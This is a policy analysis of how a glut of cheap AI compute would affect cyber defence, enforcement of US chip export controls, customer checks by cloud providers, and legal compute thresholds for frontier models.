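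People also have to check the results. The HAWK attack was easy to verify because the researchers could run it. Mythos Preview also spent a week finding a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Cheap chips would reduce the cost of the search but not the time people need to check the result.

### Whether defenders gain as much

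Defenders can use cheap compute too, and once they fix a flaw, no attacker can use it against the repaired system. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month in which teams used AI to scan public code from nine government organizations. They found 407 weaknesses for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each, and fixed all the critical ones. The choice of model mattered less than how the teams used it, and many models close to the frontier were about equally good at scanning code. Both defenders and attackers can therefore do useful scans on modest budgets.

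Tokens were probably a small part of the total cost. They cost an average of £1,400 per organization, and the teams found about 45 weaknesses in each. If each weakness took half a day to check and fix, one person would need about a month, and that work would cost several times as much as the tokens. An 87% fall in token prices would save about £1,250 per organization without reducing that work. The teams reported that AI agents produced possible findings far faster than people could check them. Later scans might find fewer weaknesses, since some of the 407 had probably built up over years.

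Large software makers are best placed to benefit because they can pay for continuous scanning and employ people to fix the flaws it finds. The Linux project alone fixed more than 1,000 flaws in October (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). At the start of November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting such flaws, which is some evidence that defenders were keeping up.

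But a fix protects only the computers that receive it, and it can show attackers what to look for on the rest. A cloud company can update its service for every customer at once, while a hospital may depend on old equipment that it can't easily take offline. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC blames years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organizations exposed. Even if chips were cheap, these organizations would still need money for new equipment and for staff to install updates.

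The case for optimism rests partly on open models helping defenders too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defense that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't adapt that quickly. Hugging Face also employs many software engineers, so its experience is a poor guide to what a hospital could do.

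David Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defenses aren't yet reliable enough. A mistake by a defender's agent could shut down a system that people depend on, while an attacker may lose only one target. Defenders so have more reason to keep a person in charge, and cheap compute doesn't make that person faster. Yet the NCSC says that standard security practices would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it has seen.

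The lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders a head start, and AISI's December results suggest that lag has broadly held since July. If a glut helped open-weight developers catch up sooner, organizations would have less time to find and fix their security weaknesses, and those that take months to install an update would suffer most.

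## Could bankruptcies and second-hand sales weaken export controls?

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, mainly to keep them from China's military and leading AI developers. Those restrictions would still apply to a bankrupt company's chips, but they would be harder to enforce. The job of checking buyers would pass from Nvidia and the server makers to lenders, court-appointed trustees and dealers, who know less about export law and have more reason to sell quickly.

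### Why the controls follow the chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of chips from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which change a chip's user or use within one foreign country. The controls cover the H100, the H200 and Blackwell chips, and the servers that contain them.

Anyone sending these chips to China needs a license. Anyone supplying a company elsewhere abroad also needs one if the company's headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. That requirement dates from November 2023, and the Bureau of Industry and Security restated it in May in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

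The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, extended the license requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that chips will be passed on to forbidden users. The rule also limits renting compute to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that these limits apply to whoever holds the chips, even if they had no role in the original sale.

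An American bankruptcy court can sell chips free of creditors' claims, but a license requirement isn't a debt. A building sold free of its mortgage still has to meet the fire code, and the buyer of a bankrupt neocloud's servers still has to obey export law. The main cases are:

| Where the chip is | Who buys it | License |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A company that will use it there | Not needed |
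| United States | A customer in China | Needed |
| Germany | A company with no Chinese parent | Usually not needed |
| Malaysia | An American company | Not needed if the seller reports the sale |
| Malaysia | Any other company | Needed |
| Anywhere abroad | A company with a Chinese parent | Needed |

### What a trustee or lender would have to check

A trustee, lender or auctioneer selling chips has to find out how powerful they are, where they are going, who ultimately owns the buyer and what the buyer will do with them. It also has to consider how the chips got where they are, because American export rules forbid anyone to sell, buy, finance or store a controlled chip they know was exported illegally. A lender could therefore repossess a cluster and find that it can't legally sell some of the chips. Deliberately not asking doesn't protect the seller, because the rules treat willful blindness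 as knowledge.

These sellers have weak incentives to check buyers closely. A trustee has to raise money for creditors, a lender wants its money back before the chips lose more value, and an auctioneer usually earns a commission. A buyer who can't get chips legally may well offer the highest price. Unlike Nvidia and the server makers, a bankrupt neocloud has no future business to lose if its customers divert chips.

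Bankruptcy trustees may also lack expertise in export controls. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that when BIS stopped enforcing a later rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, companies asked whether the 2023 requirement still applied. If chip exporters were unsure which rules were in force, a trustee handling a GPU cluster for the first time could easily make a mistake. The employees who knew where each server was and what its first buyer had promised may also have left before the trustee arrived.

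Large bankruptcy sales take place in public, which gives them a safeguard that ordinary resale lacks. Bidders have to identify themselves, and the government can object, as the Defense Department and the FBI did when Hutchison tried to buy into Global Crossing. The likely buyers of a whole cluster are also big companies that want the site and would leave the chips in place. The risk is probably greater a year or two later, when the buyer replaces the old servers and sells them to dealers without court supervision.

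### Diversion cases in 2025 and 2026

The largest American case concerns new servers. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from March 2026, describes a Southeast Asian company that in 2024 and 2025 bought about $2.5 billion of servers from an American manufacturer co-founded by one of the defendants. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. At $40,000 per chip, $510 million would buy about 12,750 chips, nearly four times the number of H100s needed for a 10^25-operation training run in 90 days.

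On December 8, prosecutors added a Chinese executive to the case. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), he used his companies to order servers for customers in China and for Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore. He and one other defendant are fugitives. The manufacturer's co-founder is awaiting trial, and no court has yet tested the allegations.

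The press had already reported on a relationship between a former Megaspeed executive and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Justice Department says it has no evidence that Huang broke the law, according to Scribner's *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (2026). Megaspeed reportedly bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, but that doesn't show that it smuggled any. The company says it takes export controls "extremely seriously" and has hired a law firm to count all its GPUs, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

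The Ministry of Home Affairs (2026), in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang*, reports that police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offense over possible false declarations about servers, but concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in the company. Police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. Singapore has also charged four people and four companies with offenses that include fraud in buying servers.

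Prosecutors have also brought several smaller cases. In October 2026, American authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company and accused him of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an alleged attempt to obtain millions of dollars' worth of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 servers. American officials say 17 people have been charged in six investigations under the Trump administration, involving semiconductors worth billions of dollars.

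These figures are a poor guide to total smuggling because they include only what investigators have traced, and adding them together could count some servers twice. Even the full $2.5 billion in the March indictment would have bought only about 62,500 chips, or 0.6% of the AI chips shipped in 2025. But $2.5 billion is more than eleven times what the Chinese developer Z.ai spent on research compute in a year, so diversion that barely affects the world market could still matter a lot to a few Chinese companies.

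The cases also provide little direct evidence about second-hand chips, since the biggest alleged scheme used new servers from the factory. They are more informative about the speed of enforcement. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, according to The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026). The indictment that names the company followed about a year and a half later, whereas the alleged $510 million diversion took weeks. A wave of quick bankruptcy sales could leave investigators much further behind.

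### What a glut would do to diversion

A glut would multiply the possible sellers. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, which stopped direct purchases. If dozens of owners were trying to sell nearly new chips, a company on that list would have many other sellers to try. Nvidia announced wider export control programs on November 30 (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*), but a manufacturer has much less influence over chips it sold years ago.

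The effect on smugglers' profits is harder to predict. Their profit depends on the difference between a chip's price in China and its price elsewhere. Suppose a chip costs $40,000 outside China and sells for $60,000 inside, a markup of $20,000. If a glut cuts the outside price to $15,000 and the controls keep chips scarce enough in China to hold the price there at $60,000, the markup rises to $45,000. The Chinese price would have to fall to $35,000 for the markup to return to $20,000.

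A global bust could weaken demand for smuggled chips in China, because Chinese companies might earn less from AI and could buy more Chinese-made chips or legally imported American ones. But the alleged smuggling in 2024 and 2025 took place while H100 rental prices were falling elsewhere. A glut therefore seems more likely to increase diversion than to reduce it, unless the United States also allows many more legal sales.

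Who ends up with the chips would matter at least as much as the price. If Nvidia, through its backstops, or a few hyperscalers absorbed most of the surplus, officials would have a handful of large, identifiable companies to watch. They would have many more sales to check if the servers went to hundreds of small owners. Export controls would therefore be hardest to enforce in the kind of bust that gave small buyers the most access.

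### Chips in America and chips already abroad

A stranded chip in Texas still has to go through American export procedures before it can legally leave the country. American investigators and courts can also pursue its seller.

Identical chips in Southeast Asia have already left the United States, so American officials need local help to find out where they go next. Singapore says it doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although it prosecutes false declarations under its own law. BIS could inspect Megaspeed in June 2025 only because the check was voluntary. Singapore also says it has repeatedly asked the United States for help getting information from an American server supplier and has received little help.

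The November rule gives Washington more legal power over these chips. The Indonesian site that Nvidia is backing could hold about 170,000 GB300s. If the operator failed, an Indonesian company would need an American license to take over the chips, while an American company wouldn't. That could make the chips easier to track, but it would also give American buyers an advantage in a sale that might have brought in new owners. The United States can also pressure governments. BIS warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter chip licensing.

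Location also affects which chips can legally go to China. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that since January 15, 2026, BIS has reviewed exports of H200-class chips from the United States to China case by case, whereas it previously refused them by default. Exporters must certify that there is enough US supply, have the chips tested in the United States, and meet conditions on customer checks and remote access. Blackwell chips are too powerful to qualify.

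In a glut, the supply condition would be easy to meet. The policy could then let American owners of surplus H200s sell them legally to Chinese customers, if used chips can meet the other conditions. Owners of H200s located in Malaysia couldn't use the policy to sell those chips, since it covers only exports from the United States.

### Political pressure to relax the controls

Smuggling might matter less than a decision in Washington to allow more sales. *Thinking the Thinkable on an AI Market Correction* (War on the Rocks, 2025), by Joseph Webster of the Atlantic Council, argues that a chip glut would strengthen calls to loosen the controls. As their earnings fell, chipmakers would present sales of less advanced chips to China as a way to support an important American industry. A recession would also make trade with China more attractive, and Beijing could ask for chips in return.

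Webster points to a precedent from August 2025, when the Trump administration allowed Nvidia and AMD to sell certain chips to China in exchange for 15% of the revenue. A government short of tax income in a recession would have a reason to repeat that arrangement. Neoclouds and their lenders might join the chipmakers in lobbying for such sales, since Chinese demand would raise the value of the chips that secure their loans. Chipmakers would also have a reason to support exports of used chips, which would otherwise compete with new ones at home.

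Chatham House thinks a bust might lead the United States to tighten controls instead. Policy has since moved in both directions. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers, about two months after H100 rents reached their low. BIS tightened its rules in November 2026, when rents were much higher. The timing fits Webster's argument, but two decisions are weak evidence, and the Megaspeed scandal is a more obvious reason for the tightening.

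Webster wants Congress to set a minimum level of control in law, so that the president would need congressional approval to loosen controls substantially. That would directly address the pressure he describes, though it would also make it harder to relax a rule that had stopped working. He also recommends increasing BIS's budget and passing the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would give American customers priority in buying advanced chips. That priority is valuable in a shortage, but the bill would hold back few exports in a glut because American customers could already buy all the chips they wanted.

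Congress may add chip controls to the annual defense bill. By mid-October the House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that senators were considering adding three chip security bills. Negotiators were due to settle the final text in December.

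### Location checks

One of the three is the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify where exported chips are. *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, calls location verification a key proposal for strengthening enforcement. The strictest version measures how long a chip takes to respond to a signal. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip takes four milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 400 kilometers away. That wouldn't give the chip's exact location, but it would show that the chip isn't in Shenzhen.

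The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could meet them. Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account. A glut would make tracking harder, because chips can't report their location when they are switched off, and many surplus chips would be in storage for ordinary commercial reasons.

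Under the bill, the Commerce Department could choose on-site audits instead of signals, according to Rehman (2026) in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits when surprise inspections would work better, and that Commerce would have up to a year to impose the requirement. But the bill's wording would be useful in a bust because it covers reexports and in-country transfers as well as exports, so it could apply to an old chip when its owner resells it abroad.

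### Registers and conditions on bankruptcy sales

A resale register would record each chip's serial number and every change of owner, as governments do for cars. A bankruptcy trustee could then check a server's history without relying on the failed company's records. Megaspeed hired a law firm to count its own GPUs, which suggests how useful an up-to-date record would be. But manufacturers were on course to ship more than 26 million AI chips in 2025 and 2026 combined, which would be hard to track, and people diverting chips would be unlikely to report their sales honestly. The register would work better if lenders refused to accept unregistered chips as collateral and manufacturers refused to repair them.

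Bankruptcy courts could also attach conditions to sales, such as requiring bidders to disclose their ultimate owners, giving BIS 30 days to object, and making the buyer report any later resale. Creditors would complain about the delay, but if the chips had five useful years left, a $430 million cluster would lose only about $7 million of its value in 30 days. Creditors could lose more if bidders drop out because they don't want to reveal their owners or accept limits on resale.

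The conditions would work best for chips in the United States, where enforcement is already strongest. A receiver selling servers in Malaysia would answer to a Malaysian court, which might have no reason to impose the conditions. American lenders could partly make up for this by writing the same conditions into their loans before the chips leave the country. But in a boom, borrowers may choose lenders that don't require them.

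## Can cloud providers still know their customers in a fragmented market?

A customer in one country can rent a chip in another without buying or moving it. Know-your-customer rules address this kind of access by requiring providers to establish who their customers are, often who owns them, and sometimes what they are doing, much as a bank must before it opens an account.

Officials need different information about cloud customers depending on their job. Officials enforcing export controls need to know whether a customer belongs to a Chinese company, while investigators tracing a cyberattack need the name behind an account. Regulators worried about dangerous new models also need to know how much compute each customer rents.

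Knowing customers is easiest when a few companies own most of the chips. The five largest hyperscalers, which held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, have compliance staff and can add up everything a customer rents from them. If a customer spreads its work across ten small providers, each sees only part of it.

### The proposal of January 2024

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The rule would have required the companies to identify each customer's ultimate owner, make sure their foreign resellers ran the same checks, and tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

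The reporting duty lost its legal basis when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, before Commerce had adopted a final rule. The identity checks remained possible because they were based on a separate order, which Trump had signed at the end of his first term. But in November 2026 his administration addressed rented compute by amending the export regulations, and it left the 2024 proposal unfinished.

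Officials also tried narrower measures. Under the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a cloud provider at risk of aiding an export violation was supposed to ask whether its customer intended to export the trained model, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The government never enforced the rule and has formally withdrawn it.

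The policy that lets some H200-class chips go to China also requires the company receiving them to run "rigorous" customer checks to prevent unauthorized remote use, according to a notice in the Federal Register. The company has little reason to do this well, because it would be turning away paying customers on Washington's behalf.

### The rule in force since November 19, 2026

BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy Blackwell chips could therefore rent them abroad. One such company, INF Tech, rented 2,300 Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data center, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Wiley thinks the interim final rule narrows the old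 exemption considerably but does not abolish it.

The rule regulates rentals by requiring licenses for the chips. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers controlled chips needs a license if they know the chips will go to a data center supplying a "significant" amount of compute to Chinese companies or others covered by the 2023 license requirement. The rule covers direct and indirect access. If a data center takes on such customers after it receives the chips, its owner or operator may need a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications case by case.

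"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of roughly 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. A B200 scores about 36,000, so the limit is about 333 B200s. If INF Tech's 2,300 chips were B200s, their total would be almost seven times the limit.

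Data centers must conduct "robust due diligence" on their customers, including anyone who owns or controls them indirectly. Data centers that were already supplying this much compute to covered companies have until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

Commercial recommender systems are exempt. A provider renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese retailer may therefore need a license if the retailer trains a chatbot on them, but not if it uses them to recommend products to shoppers. The provider can't tell which from the retailer's name, so it has to trust the retailer or examine what it runs on the chips.

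### What the rule leaves unsettled

Providers can't always tell whether they are over the limit. The rule adds together "linked data centers" that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on both the limit and the way sites are combined. Wiley describes the limit as applying to compute supplied to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". If the limit applies to each customer separately, a data center could rent 700 H100s to each of ten Chinese startups without a license, but if it applies to their combined use, the second startup would put the data center over it.

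Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable". The dispute matters to secondhand buyers because they are barred from knowingly buying illegally exported chips. The public can comment on the rule until January 19, so these points may change. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to BIS, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. BIS will therefore be in the unusual position of interpreting a text that others drafted.

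The largest gap is inside the United States. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies may still legally build data centers there and use them from abroad. Export rules do not cover the chips in those data centers because the chips never leave the country. Under the 2024 proposal, providers would at least have had to identify their foreign customers. If a bust left many chips idle in America, their owners could rent them out without the customer checks that the new rule requires of data centers abroad, although other sanctions would still apply.

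Congress may close that gap. In January 2026 the House voted 369–22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to cloud computing. In December, Nanos and colleagues still listed the bill as pending.

Stricter rules can also leave the government with less information. According to a survey that Gear Live cites from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, US agencies get some view of what Chinese companies are building when those companies rent American-linked compute. If the companies move to Chinese data centers, the agencies lose that view. This is a good reason to monitor some customers rather than ban them, but only if someone examines what the providers record.

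### Why enforcement is easier in a shortage

So far, some of the strongest pressure on neoclouds has come from their suppliers. According to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), sellers of Nvidia chips have told neoclouds they won't supply any GPUs if any of the capacity goes to Chinese companies. That is stricter than both the government's limit and Nvidia's earlier refusal to supply companies that rented more than half their GPUs to Chinese customers. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that banks have paused loans for related projects. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule came out.

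This pressure works because neoclouds want more chips and more credit. In a glut, a neocloud with half its servers empty doesn't need more chips, so refusing to sell it any is a weak threat, as is the official warning about future export restrictions. If it did want more, it could look for them secondhand. Thousands of B300s have gone on sale since the rule took effect, many of them originally intended for data centers serving Chinese companies.

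Lenders would keep some influence while the neocloud owed them money, but they would also want its servers to bring in revenue. The government could still prosecute violations, but it would have to investigate many struggling companies one at a time, without as much help from a few suppliers that can refuse to supply any of them.

### Brokers, subtenants and decentralized networks

Three kinds of rental put someone between the customer and the company that runs the chips, or do without a single provider altogether:

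| | Who knows the customer | What the chip's operator can see | Who is legally the provider | Capacity shown in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker or resale marketplace | The broker or marketplace, and sometimes the cloud company | Chips in use, power and network traffic | The cloud company, or the broker if it resells in its own name | In early 2026, half the providers SemiAnalysis asked had no Hopper chips left |
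| Subletting by a developer | The developer | The same, under the developer's account | The developer to its subtenant, and the cloud company to the developer | No reliable total for startups; SpaceX is offering 50,000 H200s that it owns |
| Decentralized compute network | Possibly nobody | Each owner sees its own machines | Unclear | About 160 B200s at once in Covenant-72B |

If a broker only introduces a customer to a cloud company, the company still signs the contract and can run its own checks. But if the broker buys GPU-hours and resells them, the broker becomes the cloud company's customer, and the company may never learn who uses the chips. Online marketplaces can work either way, and some owners of the machines may know their customers only as accounts on the marketplace.

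Subletting leaves customer checks to companies that never expected to do them. Suppose a startup has rented 512 H100s for a year and no longer needs half of them. It may have no compliance staff, and it will mainly care whether a subtenant can pay. The new rule's reference to indirect access should cover a large sublet to a Chinese company abroad, but 256 H100s are only about a third of the limit. The case is simpler for developers that own their chips. When SpaceX rents out its own servers, it is the provider and knows its direct customer.

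A decentralized compute network pools chips from many independent owners and rents them out through shared software. Customers may pay from a cryptocurrency account with no name attached. The law could treat either each owner or the company that maintains the software as the provider, and if there is no such company, it might be unclear who is responsible. If owners had to check customers, someone who contributed a single server might have to investigate a multinational customer.

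Covenant-72B's developers published their names, while the owners of the chips could stay unknown, which is the reverse of the usual identity problem. Requiring providers to identify their customers would have revealed little about the model, because its existence was already public.

A network's advertised total can include chips that are switched off, busy elsewhere or too slow to be useful. Covenant's 160 or so B200s are a better measure of how much compute can work together. They score about 5.8 million units, less than half the limit in the November rule, while SpaceX's 50,000 H200s score about 66 times the limit. The largest known blocks of spare compute in late 2026 therefore belong to companies that can afford to check their customers.

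A bust could change that if creditors sold servers from many neoclouds to small owners, but a marketplace of separate eight-chip servers would still not be a training cluster.

### Which work would escape notice

An operator can usually recognize a large training run without reading the customer's files. A 90-day run of 10^25 operations needs 3,250 H100s, more than four times the limit, in servers rated at over four megawatts in total. The cloud company, its landlord and its network suppliers would all know about a customer that size. A fragmented market would make such a run harder to organize but wouldn't do much to hide it.

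Splitting the training run across distant sites makes it technically harder, and the rule already counts linked data centers together. BIS could clarify whether this includes sites with different owners that are training the same model.

Smaller training runs are more likely to escape notice. The limit applies to how much compute a customer can use at one time, not the total. At 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s could perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations in a year, and could match the training compute of DeepSeek's R1 in about five months. Renting them for a year would cost about $20 million at late-November prices and $2.7 million at $0.40 an hour per chip. A glut would therefore let more organizations afford substantial training runs that stay below the limit.

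Fine-tuning and inference are much harder to spot. Fine-tuning Covenant-72B took about 4,500 H100-hours, or six hours on 760 chips. The HAWK cryptography project cost $100,000, which would rent only about 45 H100s for a month even if all of it went on chips. Inference looks much the same from outside whether a company is answering customers' questions or attacking someone's network. A usage threshold low enough to catch an attacker would also flag thousands of ordinary businesses.

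For that kind of misuse, customer records would be most useful after an attack, when investigators have traced it to a particular server and need to know who was renting it. The records have to trace the rental through each broker and subtenant to a real person or company, and that tracing is more likely to fail in a fragmented market. They don't have to include what every customer does with its chips.

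SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese laboratories may respond to the November rule by training models at home and running them abroad. This is plausible because restricting large foreign clusters would push training into China, but the laboratories could still serve many users with smaller amounts of rented compute.

### What better checks would cost

Checking every customer thoroughly would burden small providers most, and a glut would add to that burden by lowering rental prices. Suppose a basic identity check costs $200. A customer renting one eight-chip H100 server for a week pays about $4,140 at late-November prices, so the check adds 5% to the bill. At $0.40 per chip-hour, the rent is $538 and the same check adds 37%. Small laboratories might go back to the hyperscalers, which can spread the cost of checking over many more rentals.

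A volume trigger avoids most of this by reserving the expensive checks for large customers. If investigating a company's ownership costs $5,000, that is 0.3% of the bill for renting 760 H100s for a month at current prices, and about 2% at $0.40 per GPU-hour. Providers could keep a simple record of smaller customers.

The trigger should be an amount of compute, because larger training runs would fall under a spending limit as rents fell. One million dollars rents about 325,000 H100-hours now and would rent 2.5 million at $0.40 an hour, near the price floor. A training run of 10^24 operations costs $2.2 million today, enough to set off a $1 million trigger, but at $0.40 an hour it would cost only $280,000 and fall below the trigger.

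Resellers need duties of their own, and the 2024 proposal to make cloud companies responsible for their foreign resellers was a sensible starting point. The same principle could apply to subletting. A developer that sublets more than, say, 100 H100s could be required to identify the subtenant to the cloud company, which would run the check. This would spare startups most of the work, but they might not want to give the cloud company a list of customers it could poach. An independent checking service could instead confirm that a subtenant was acceptable without passing on its name, and release the name only if investigators had a lawful reason to ask for it.

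Shared reporting would help identify large customers who spread their rentals across many providers. If ten companies each rent 100 H100s to the same customer, none of them has reason to think the customer is large, but an agency that received all ten reports could add them up. The agency would need reports on customers far below the limit, though, and those would reveal which startups were preparing large training runs, information that competitors and foreign spies would like to have. The agency could reduce this risk by collecting only a company's registration number, the number and type of chips, and the dates, and by deleting the reports after a fixed period. Exporters using the November rule's exemption for American companies in five countries already have to file monthly reports, so periodic reporting would not be new to the industry.

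Hosting companies could provide an independent check on the operators. They charge by the kilowatt, and a customer at the November limit would use H100 servers rated at about one megawatt in total, or Blackwell racks drawing about half that. Hosting companies could therefore report who operates each large installation without learning anything about its users. These reports could also help officials find unreported chips. Nanos and colleagues say they have consistently counted many more GPUs leaving the supply chain than they can account for in reported data centers outside China.

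A hosting duty that started at half a megawatt would exempt universities and small companies with a few servers. It would reveal little about decentralized networks, whose machines may be spread across many buildings, but it would cover the sites where most large training happens. Outside the United States it would depend on local governments, and Gear Live expects those in Southeast Asia to resent Washington telling local data centers whom they may serve. These governments might be more willing to keep such a register themselves, especially if it also helped them plan their electricity supply.

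## What do compute thresholds catch when compute is cheap?

Customer checks can show officials who is renting large amounts of compute. Compute thresholds determine which of the models trained with it create legal duties for their developers. Lawmakers set the current limits on operations when chips were expensive, so mostly wealthy developers could reach them. In a glut, developers with much less money could reach them too.

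### The thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, as *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* notes. The developer can contest that presumption, and the European Commission can also classify models below the threshold as posing a systemic risk. The Commission's 2025 guidelines give a lower figure, 10^23 operations, as a rough guide to which models count as general-purpose.

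California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26 operations. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. It took effect in January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* amended the state's RAISE Act to match. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

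| Law | Operations | Developer's yearly revenue | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^23 | Any | Technical documents and a summary of the training data |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Any | The same, plus testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | 10^26 | Any | A short report on each new model, and incident reports |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | 10^26 | Over $500 million | The same, plus a published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments |

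The short report is easy to write. It gives the developer's website and contact details, the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, and any restrictions on its use. Incident reports take more preparation, because developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York.

New York originally identified large developers by their compute. The 2026 amendments replaced that test with the revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amended law's main penalty clause, which sets fines of up to $3 million, applies only to large developers. A smaller company that trained a model above the compute threshold would have duties, but the state could not use that clause to fine it for ignoring them.

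### What it costs to reach each line

This table uses the reference prices and the conversion from H100-hours to operations given earlier.

| H100 rent per hour | 10^23 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.08 (late November 2026) | $216,000 | $22 million | $216 million |
| $1.00 (deep glut) | $70,000 | $7 million | $70 million |
| $0.40 (near the floor) | $28,000 | $2.8 million | $28 million |
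| *H100s needed for a 90-day run* | *33* | *3,250* | *32,500* |

The table covers only the final training run, which is perhaps a sixth of a developer's research compute. A company that trains a 10^26 model at $0.40 per chip-hour would therefore spend about $168 million on compute in total, plus staff costs. It would also need 32,500 chips with fast links between them, which only a few owners could supply even in a glut.

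The table assumes 16-bit arithmetic, which can make the thresholds look more expensive to reach than they are. An H100 can perform about twice as many operations per hour on 8-bit numbers. Both state laws count "integer or floating-point operations" without mentioning their size, so a developer using 8-bit numbers could reach 10^26 for about half the price. In a reply on the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov puts the difference at 4.4-fold on Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. Two developers could therefore spend the same amount on the same hardware and end up on opposite sides of the threshold if they use numbers of different sizes.

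### More developers above the line

A glut would matter most for the European threshold, because it is ten times lower and has no revenue test. If meeting the systemic-risk duties costs a developer $1 million per model, it adds about 5% to the cost of a 10^25 run at today's rents, 14% at $1.00 per chip-hour and 36% at $0.40.

Some of the newcomers would be small. Marin, the open project with ten full-time staff, planned a run of about 2.7 × 10^24 operations, roughly a quarter of the European threshold for the extra duties. That much compute costs about $5.8 million at late-November H100 rents. At $0.40 an hour, the same money would buy twice as many operations as the threshold.

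In California and New York, a glut would mainly add developers with less than $500 million in revenue. They would have to file the short reports and incident reports but would not need the safety framework. New York also exempts its accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research.

Whether the law should cover these developers depends on its purpose. If the aim is to find dangerous models, a threshold in operations should cover more developers as compute gets cheaper. A model trained with 10^26 operations is no safer because its developer got the chips cheaply, and a small company may have fewer people to test it. But wider coverage means more work for both regulators and small companies. Regulators would have a lot to do even without a glut, since the forecast is for 103 to 306 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028.

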